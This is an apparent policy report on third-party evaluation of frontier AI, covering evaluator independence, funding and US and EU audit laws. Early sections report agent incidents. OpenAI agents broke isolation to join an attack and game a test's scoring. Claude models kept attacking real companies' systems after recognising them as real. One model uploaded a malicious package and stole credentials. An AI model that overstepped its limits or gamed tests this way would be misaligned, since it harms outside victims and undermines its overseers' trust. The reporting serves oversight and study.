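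According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, one per agent run, which included the raw chains of thought. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the investigation's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in METR's post.

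OpenAI already knew that its agents were responsible, but METR gave a much fuller account of their behavior. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board without permission, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. That makes the attack look like a more extreme form of the cheating METR had seen in GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that accepted this explanation would look for the cause in how it rewards models during training, as well as in how it contains them during tests.

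The investigation did not cover that training. It was limited to 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had investigated and repaired the damage. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, which helped keep the two accounts separate but meant that METR could not check OpenAI's version in its own post. The investigation is a good source on what the agents did that week, but a much weaker one on why they had become inclined to do it or whether OpenAI has solved the problem.

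### Tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said the models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator.

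The tests were capture-the-flag games. The machines were connected to the internet, but Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular.

In the first incident, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real site and attacked it instead. Over four runs, it took passwords and other credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

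In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried and failed to find money for a phone number to register one. It then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

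In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the target as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of them until late July, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three incidents within two days. It stopped its cyber evaluations on the first day and told Irregular and the victims the following week.

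Other developers' models had done the same. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a report that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. According to the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents involving Irregular. One evaluator's mistake thus affected four of the largest developers.

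In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the incidents to a single scenario and says its customers' later disclosures did not describe materially separate ones. This explains the attacks on the company with the matching name, but not all of Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario.

Irregular's account better explains why nobody noticed. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations for a customer. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Anthropic's rate was about one in 23,500. A monitor that looks for attacks is of little help because the model is supposed to be attacking something. The monitor would have to check whether each target was inside the simulation. Blocking all traffic to the outside would be simpler, but Irregular argues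 that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after identifying the target as real. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour. The two older models behaved worse than the newest one, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

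Tests of this kind are riskier than they look because evaluators deliberately remove protections to see a model's full ability. These models kept their safety training but ran without the public versions' classifiers and monitoring, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. The test environment therefore has to be secure, but Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have relied on the other to ensure that. Irregular has since disabled the scenario and plans to document each set-up with its customers and recheck invented names before every run. Anthropic is extending its monitoring of test transcripts and will check its vendors' work more. It also entered talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

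### METR's own security

METR says a first scan found no evidence of its agents hacking anyone during evaluations, but people have attacked METR itself. The two incidents it disclosed in August did little damage, although METR (2026) considers both near-misses.

In March a researcher put an AI-written dashboard online on a personal cloud machine. A flaw silently disabled its login, and an attacker got an API key by asking the agent running there for it. Over three weeks the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of credits for public models, which a developer had given METR. METR did not notice, partly because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing and produce many strange errors, and partly because it was not being billed for the credits.

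In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data in a database that also held, by mistake, some sensitive material from AI models. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR had taken the viewer offline after a warning about the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. METR believes the attackers never found it.

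The researcher in the March case had no access to sensitive models or information, so METR's internal barriers probably limited the harm. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public services from its internal ones and added alerts on spending. Still, developers that refuse access on security grounds can now cite actual incidents.

### Whether evaluation mainly helps developers

Some critics think outside evaluation does more harm than good. Evaluators hope that a worrying result will keep a dangerous model off the market, but that only works if the law makes developers act on the result. Without such a law, the critics say, a developer gets free testing and credit for inviting independent experts, and gives up almost nothing. They also think developers should have to show that their work is safe, whereas evaluators let them continue until somebody else shows that it isn't.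 And evaluators depend on developers for access, hire from them and move in the same circles, so they may share the developers' assumptions and be slow to criticise.

Defenders reply that some laws on frontier AI exist, and that stricter ones will be easier to pass if competent evaluators and tested methods are already available. They compare this with American drug regulation, which got its real powers in 1962 after a disaster but could build on earlier, weaker laws. On the burden of proof, they say that anyone who wants a new law has to persuade legislators that it is needed, and that evaluations can supply the evidence. They accept that evaluators and developers share staff, but say the same is true of banks and their regulators because few people have the expertise, and they would rather judge evaluators by their work.

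The critics are largely right that outside evaluators have little power over developers' decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without AISI's confirmation that the final safeguards worked. Anthropic published an inadequate argument about Opus 4.6 and kept selling the model. Anthropic also already knew about the problem that Apollo warned of in the Opus 4 snapshot. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's article, doesn't think testing is useless, but he concludes, much as the critics do, that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release.

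METR's May review also illustrates their complaint about the burden of proof. Anthropic had not made its case, so METR supplied some of the missing evidence and agreed with the conclusion. If developers had been required to prove safety, Anthropic would have had to fix its argument before going ahead.

There is less support in the record for the charge that evaluators merely lend developers legitimacy. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports was poorly argued and that Anthropic had plausibly passed a threshold it claimed not to have reached. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". But METR also agreed in all three of its reviews of the February and August reports that the risk was low, and a company can quote that conclusion and leave out the rest.

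It is harder to say whether evaluation has drawn effort away from regulation, because we can't know what the same people would otherwise have done. At least some of the work has reached lawmakers. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face attack and the wider pattern of incidents.

A related worry is that evaluators make people complacent when they report that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe. But according to thezvi, METR's November study led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

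## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic gave METR access as an embedded evaluator five months after METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk arguments, so an evaluator can sometimes criticise a developer without losing access. But METR takes no payment from developers, which makes it easier for METR to criticise them. Some evaluators do take payment, and all those that test unreleased models need the developers' cooperation.

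Ties that can bias an evaluator include fees, free computing, access to unreleased models, shares in the developer, career ties, common donors and other business with the developer. The developer can also usually choose a different evaluator next time. A rule against one of these ties often leaves the others in place.

### Fees, free computing and access

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that needs steady work from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. It can do so without lying, because results are often ambiguous, as with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that wants another contract can choose the most favourable reading it can defend.

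Developers have paid outside testers for years. In its report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Google disclosed that it paid the external groups for their time. Some worked on the tests full-time and others for one to three days a week. A fee alone isn't damning, because without one Google could have used only groups that could afford to work for nothing.

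METR relies on donations rather than fees. The supporters it names include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the British AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, brought METR about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). CNBC (2026) reports that contributions to METR totalled $13.6 million in 2024, compared with the $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has probably grown less than fivefold.

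METR has also become stricter about donors. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, describes an earlier policy under which METR was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That policy allowed METR to take a good deal of money from people whose wealth depended on the companies it was assessing. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier developers, which should also cover gifts routed through somebody else's fund.

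But METR still accepts free use of the developers' models for evaluations, research and engineering. The credits that an attacker used up in METR's name in the spring came from a single developer and were worth about $600,000. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledges that free use and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Larger donations could pay for the computing, but only the developer can give METR access to an unreleased model.

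The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that dependence on funding limits how much an evaluator can criticise, while dependence on access limits what it can find out, and that METR has solved only the funding problem. The distinction is useful, but dependence on access can also affect how an evaluator words its findings. After the Hugging Face investigation, for which METR took no payment, METR and Redwood Research said that they had been wary of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, this concern shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by the findings, but they had considered future access for themselves and other evaluators when deciding how to word them.

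Access also restricts what an evaluator's staff may say elsewhere. According to an excerpt from its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. It also asks them to avoid sweeping claims outside official communication, such as that a named company has nothing close to some capability. These rules are sensible because a casual remark could reveal a secret, but they leave some of the best-informed people outside the companies less free than most outsiders to talk about them.

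### Shares, careers and friendships

According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), staff whom an evaluator hires from a developer may still hold shares in that developer, which they often can't sell for some time. A finding that delayed a release could then reduce their savings. An evaluator can address this fairly easily by asking staff about their holdings and not assigning them to work on any developer whose shares they own.

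Conflicts of interest created by future jobs are harder to control. Koivula and Tlaie compare an assessor who later joins a company they assessed to a regulator who moves to a firm they once oversaw. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff while pay at those companies is soaring. A researcher who expects to apply to Anthropic in two years has some reason to be tactful about the company, even if METR as a whole has none. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would also make jobs at evaluators less attractive.

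Evaluators who used to work at an AI company won't necessarily be lenient toward it. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI and left in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

Evaluators can also have social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will usually have crossed with those of the people they assess. He is probably right, and a rule against all such ties would leave few qualified people. METR says that its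 conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Readers can judge that balance only if METR discloses the remaining ties, which it has promised to do in its assessments of companies.

### Commercial evaluators and Accenture

Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. The incentives of a commercial evaluator like Vals depend largely on who buys its work. A bank choosing between two models wants to know the faults of both, so an evaluator that sells to banks gains by finding them. If the same evaluator sells to developers, its customers may prefer a flattering score.

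Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, has closer ties to a developer. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, to test safeguards and assess whether the models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The partnership promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

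For a company as large as Accenture, the fee is probably a smaller problem than its business interest in Claude. Accenture and Anthropic both gain when businesses buy Claude, and a harsh finding by Faculty could hurt sales that another part of Accenture is trying to make. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. There is no evidence that Faculty has softened its findings, and its work has barely begun. But if Faculty needs Anthropic's approval to publish, as other newcomers do, Anthropic pays for the evaluation, can block the report and shares a business with Faculty's owner, Accenture.

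Anthropic defends the arrangement on the grounds that the work is urgent and there is no settled system for funding it. It says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and it has discussed pilots in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own funds. These are reasonable grounds for paying someone now, but they are a weaker justification for choosing a firm that was already Anthropic's commercial partner.

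Apollo Research would have reasons to be tactful even if it worked for OpenAI without a fee, because OpenAI controls what Apollo sees and whether it gets another assignment. Those powers probably matter more than the size of any payment.

### What the funding study found

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the developers carried out 68% internally, and others carried out the remaining 166 or so.

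The study describes the visible third-party layer as thin. The same evaluators work with multiple developers, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate. Funding comes repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would be likely in such a small field even if funders chose at random, but the study found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce.

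That result makes accident an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the concentration changed any finding. The 68% also doesn't show how much the outside tests influenced release decisions, since one serious outside evaluation may matter more than twenty routine internal ones.

The map also includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. A secret fee would make a paid evaluator look independent, and an evaluation that a developer left out of its system card would not appear, so the field could look more independent than it is. Other omissions could make it look less independent, for instance if some evaluators have many small donors they don't name. The study is preliminary, according to its subtitle, and recommends more transparency, a wider range of funders and stronger institutions to connect the parties.

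Shared funders create a less obvious conflict of interest than fees do. An evaluator that relies on the same foundation as its rivals may hesitate to criticise their methods, and a funder's view of what is dangerous can affect which threats the whole field studies. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its supporters.

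The founders of Anthropic could become important funders too. In January 2026 all seven announced that they would give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated could amount to $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time. They named no recipients. METR's rule on donations would exclude gifts from the founders while they work at Anthropic, but an evaluator without such a rule could come to depend on money from people whose company it tests. If the money first went through a large foundation with many donors, readers might not notice the connection.

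### What evaluators have asked for

In September 2026 evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that it also calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would not meet this condition on almost any reading of "significant". The rule would benefit nonprofit evaluators by keeping large consultancies out of the work, but it is still a good rule, because Enron showed the danger of such business ties in financial auditing.

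AEF-1, a more detailed standard, sets "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations and includes questions about conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field is still quite poor.

SecureBio disclosed under AEF-1 that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, although the standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope and ended up with only four days. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but it let readers see how rushed the work had been and discount a reassuring result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms.

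If every competent evaluator refused to work for less than 20 days, a developer would have to grant the time or go without outside testing. An evaluator that refuses alone may lose the assignment to another, and SecureBio may well have thought four days of testing were better than none.

### The race to the bottom

OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside evaluation only when the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25% on having third parties replicate the company's evaluations.

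A developer that has to show somebody a favourable report can reward lenient evaluators by hiring them. Suppose two firms offer to test a model. The stricter firm wants eight weeks and full access, and is more likely to find a problem. The other needs only a week and an API. The developer picks the quicker firm, perhaps for an innocent reason such as a release date, and that firm gets the income, the experience and the next assignment. The stricter firm can lower its demands or shrink. Over several years, such choices make the field more lenient, even though no evaluator has written anything false. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators dependent on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

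Developers can also commission several reports and publish only the best. Imagine that a model has a real hazard and that each evaluator catches it with probability 0.8. A developer that commissions one report gets a clean one 20% of the time. With n evaluators whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the hazard is

P(at least one clean report) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

For three evaluators this is 1 − 0.512, or about 49%.

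| Evaluators commissioned | At least one clean report | All reports clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

Extra evaluators make a hazard much harder to miss if the developer publishes every report, but easier to miss if it publishes only the most favorable one. A reader who sees one report that found no hazard can't tell whether the developer withheld others.

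Suppose one model in ten has such a hazard and evaluators never raise false alarms. A clean report from the only evaluator lowers the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 2%. If the developer picked the most favorable of three reports, the chance falls only to about 5%. Three published clean reports would lower it to below 0.1%, but this figure relies heavily on the evaluators' mistakes being independent. If they all used the same test, they might all miss the same hazard, and a second or third report would add nothing.

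No public evidence shows a frontier developer shopping for reports in this way. Evaluators are so few that a developer would struggle to find three good ones for the same risk, and those it rejected might disclose what it had done. But the contracts would allow a mild version. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and Anthropic can withhold the reports of its newer evaluators entirely.

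Competition can also make evaluators stricter, because a developer that fears an embarrassing failure after release wants testers who find the most faults, just as companies hire hackers to attack their own systems. But this market would mostly reward finding faults that customers would soon notice, so rare hazards with catastrophic results could go untested. Evaluators would also have a reason to keep their best methods from each other. A single evaluator would avoid these problems, but nobody could check its work, and a developer that fell out with it would have no alternative.

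### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, the leading companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would have owed about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the average audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set minimum qualifications for assessors and keep a protected channel for reporting interference. Assessors would rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must.

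Under the proposal, developers would no longer pay assessors directly. The fund would also choose the assessor, so a firm would gain much less from being lenient with a particular developer. However, contributions would be voluntary unless a law required them, so a developer that disliked the fund's choices could leave. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money.

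A single fund would also worsen the concentration that the ICML study measured, since every evaluator would depend on the same funder. Several funds with different boards would lower that risk. A fund also can't give anyone access to a model. If OpenAI offered its assessor four business days of access, the assessor would have the same problem as SecureBio.

Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from German boiler inspection. After a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that later became the first TÜV, a type of inspection organisation that now also certifies cars and medical devices. Although the industry ran the association itself, its members had a reason to want honest inspections. The association also insured the boilers it inspected, so a bad boiler could cost them money. A fund that only paid assessors would not create this incentive.

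### Assignment by somebody else

A third body could assign evaluators without paying them. In a 2024 open letter, researchers asked AI companies for something similar. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that they wanted independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, partly because companies might otherwise select their own evaluators. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the letter was mainly about proprietary models with millions of users. But the idea also suits tests before release.

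Suppose a model has a hazard that three evaluators would catch with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. A developer that knows this and wants a clean report will choose the weakest evaluator, which would miss the hazard half the time. If a separate body picks the evaluator, the chance of a clean report falls to about 27% with a random pick and 10% if it picks the strongest. Assigning evaluators therefore stops developers from choosing a weak one, which a pooled fund would not do if developers could still choose whom it paid.

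Random assignment makes little sense where only one or two organisations understand a subject, as is roughly the case for several severe risks. The assigning body would also have to judge expertise, and developers would lobby it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies broker relationships between evaluators and companies and accredit evaluators. They also argue that government should play a larger role where companies and private evaluators both have conflicting incentives. Public institutes can work with classified information and don't need developers' fees, but they are expensive, and relying on them alone would do little to develop private evaluators. The law can also leave the choice to developers, as in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large developers to retain their own auditor every year, as Charnock and colleagues note.

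### Publication and penalties

Mandatory publication would prevent a developer from withholding two reports and showing the third. In the example above, the chance of a wholly clean record after three evaluations would drop from 49% to 0.8%. The rule would have to cover every evaluation a developer commissions and require the developer to register each one before the work starts. Otherwise the developer could end an unwelcome evaluation early and claim that no report existed. Illinois will require developers to publish summaries of their audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), but a summary of one audit wouldn't reveal that another evaluator had already reported a problem.

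Publication might, however, lead developers to commission fewer tests, since each one could embarrass them. That includes early tests, which are often the most useful because there is still time to fix the problems they find. A workable rule might let developers keep the results of preliminary tests private but require them to list those tests and to publish the conclusions of any evaluation of the version they release. Under this rule, a developer could still commission only one evaluator and choose a weak one.

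Penalties would make evaluators share the cost of their mistakes. An evaluator would receive a fee but would owe a much larger sum if it missed a hazard that later caused harm. Suppose again that one model in ten is hazardous, and that an extra $500,000 of work would raise the chance of catching the hazard from 0.8 to 0.95. That work would prevent a miss in 1.5% of evaluations, so an evaluator motivated only by money would do it only if a miss cost it more than about $33 million. Two such penalties would use up nearly everything METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

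Small evaluators therefore couldn't pay the fine, and large firms might protect themselves by refusing the riskiest subjects or warning about everything. There would also be disputes over whether the evaluator could have found the hazard in four days. The threat of a later fine is useless for the worst catastrophes, because nobody may survive to collect it. Koivula and Tlaie would instead make developers liable for harm and have insurers charge less for models with credible outside assessments. This would put the pressure on companies with more money, though Koivula and Tlaie admit that risks this large and systemic are hard to insure.

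### Planting flaws to test the evaluators

The figure of 0.8 in these examples is made up, because nobody knows how often real evaluators catch a hazard. One way to find out is to send them a mix of ordinary models and models with planted flaws, without telling them which is which. Anthropic and the British institute have planted hidden objectives and sandbagging in models for their auditing games, but the teams knew they were in an exercise. A secret test would measure how carefully evaluators work on an ordinary assignment, and the ordinary models would show how often they raise false alarms.

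Ten planted flaws would be enough to expose most very weak evaluators, since an evaluator that catches only half of such flaws has about a 5% chance of finding eight or more out of ten. It would take far more to distinguish a good evaluator from a very good one.

Evaluators might recognise the real model, since news of a finished training run often gets out, and those with access to the internals might identify it by its architecture. The organisers could avoid this by fine-tuning the flaws into copies of the same model, which is also much cheaper than training a flawed model from scratch. Some flaws are too dangerous to plant in a capable model, because somebody might steal the copy or use it by mistake. Organisers could plant these flaws in weaker models or use harmless stand-ins, but the results would then be less informative about the hazards that matter most.

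The developer shouldn't choose which flaws to plant, because it could give easy ones to a friendly evaluator and nearly impossible ones to a strict one. It would be better for a public institute to choose them, if the developer gave it the means to alter the models. Published catch rates would make it awkward for a developer to choose an evaluator known to miss half the planted flaws. A strict evaluator could also point to its record when a developer asked it to accept less time.

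## Laws that require or license outside evaluators

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a developer to use an outside evaluator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California will license evaluators but won't require anyone to hire them. The European Union already expects outside evaluations, but only under a voluntary code.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What the outsider checks | Who chooses the outsider | What becomes public | Start |
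|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Systemic risks of the most advanced models | The developer | Summaries, when needed to reduce risk | Duties under the AI Act apply since August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue over $500 million | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
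| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nothing | Nobody | The developer's own disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that want state designation | Risks, by methods the evaluator proposes | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | The state's criteria for designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Controls needed for compliance | The developer, from a state register | The auditor's registration details | 1 January 2029 |

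### The European code and its exemptions

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most advanced general-purpose models, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Act is vague about what this means in practice. The Code of Practice supplies the detail. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the Code voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance another way. The experts assumed that the safety duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

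According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions. One applies if the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. This makes sense for a minor update and saves scarce evaluators from repeating work. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores may differ a good deal in how often they deceive people or break rules.

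The second exemption applies if the developer can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. This may sometimes happen because there are so few evaluators, but it could also happen because the developer started looking late or offered terms that no careful evaluator would accept. How strict the exemption is therefore depends on how willing the Commission is to ask why the search failed.

The developer picks the evaluator, and no regulator has to approve the choice. An earlier draft would have given the authorities a larger role. The Decoder reported that this draft called for independent expert testing before deployment, for example by the EU's AI Office together with outside evaluators.

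A bad finding does not by itself block a release, because the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It also has to tell the AI Office what it did. The public may see much less, since the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that developers should publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, so a European developer that ignored an alarming evaluation would be taking a legal risk that an American developer currently doesn't face.

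### Illinois audits the developer's own promises

California's *SB 1047* would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to enact such a requirement. The law firm Cooley describes this as a shift from transparency to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

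Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses the danger thresholds, tests and safeguards. The auditor mainly verifies that the developer follows its framework, by checking for substantial compliance, explaining any material departures and assessing internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to run any tests on models.

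A developer could therefore set a lax threshold, apply it faithfully and pass an audit. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind now promise external evaluation only "as appropriate", which is so vague that an auditor could hardly find a breach. The law may encourage such wording, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework and can lower that risk by promising less. However, the framework must be public, so anyone can see how little the developer has promised.

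The Act does better on access. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, though an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a finding that is disputed later.

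The Act requires the auditor to have proven competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", which would clearly cover shares but may not cover a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. No state body has to approve the auditor, and the Act has no rules on rotation, so a developer can keep a lenient auditor for years or replace a strict one after its first report.

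Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state authorities also get the redacted copy. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but the Act gives auditors no comparable right, so they would have to negotiate one in their contracts.

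A critical report could give the state's attorney general, the only person who can sue under the Act, evidence that the developer didn't follow its framework, but it doesn't automatically restrict the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, and trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI. Bad publicity will probably worry developers more than the fine, so the redactions matter.

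New York's RAISE Act does not require outside review. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Illinois with both New York and California on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three states use much the same template of published frameworks and incident reports, to which Illinois adds the audit. Before the Illinois bill was signed, Akerman, another law firm, noted that neither New York nor California had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

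### The federal proposals

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the Associated Press reported that he called it an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that dropped its auditor would break its promise to the president, but it would not break the law by doing so. However, the Illinois Act prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the company would have to be careful about what it said afterwards.

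The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill that has not become law. If Congress passed it, its effect on the Illinois audits would depend on whether it overrode state law. If it didn't, Illinois law would let a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's, provided that the federal standard required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law based only on disclosure would not meet this condition, and presumably neither would a voluntary accord.

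### How licensed evaluators are supposed to work

Under the Illinois law, anyone competent and free of financial ties can be an auditor. Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want the government to license evaluators first. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, as the source of California's bill. In its full form, the design works like this:

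1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as an acceptably low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It does not prescribe the tests.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence, and each submits a plan for measuring and reducing the risks.
3. The government licenses those with adequate plans, expertise and independence, for a limited period.
4. A developer chooses one of the licensed IVOs and pays it.
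5. The IVO examines the developer and its models. It certifies those that meet its requirements and can withdraw a certificate later.
6. The developer gets something in return, for instance better protection in court.
7. The government monitors the IVOs and takes the licence away from any that do poor work.

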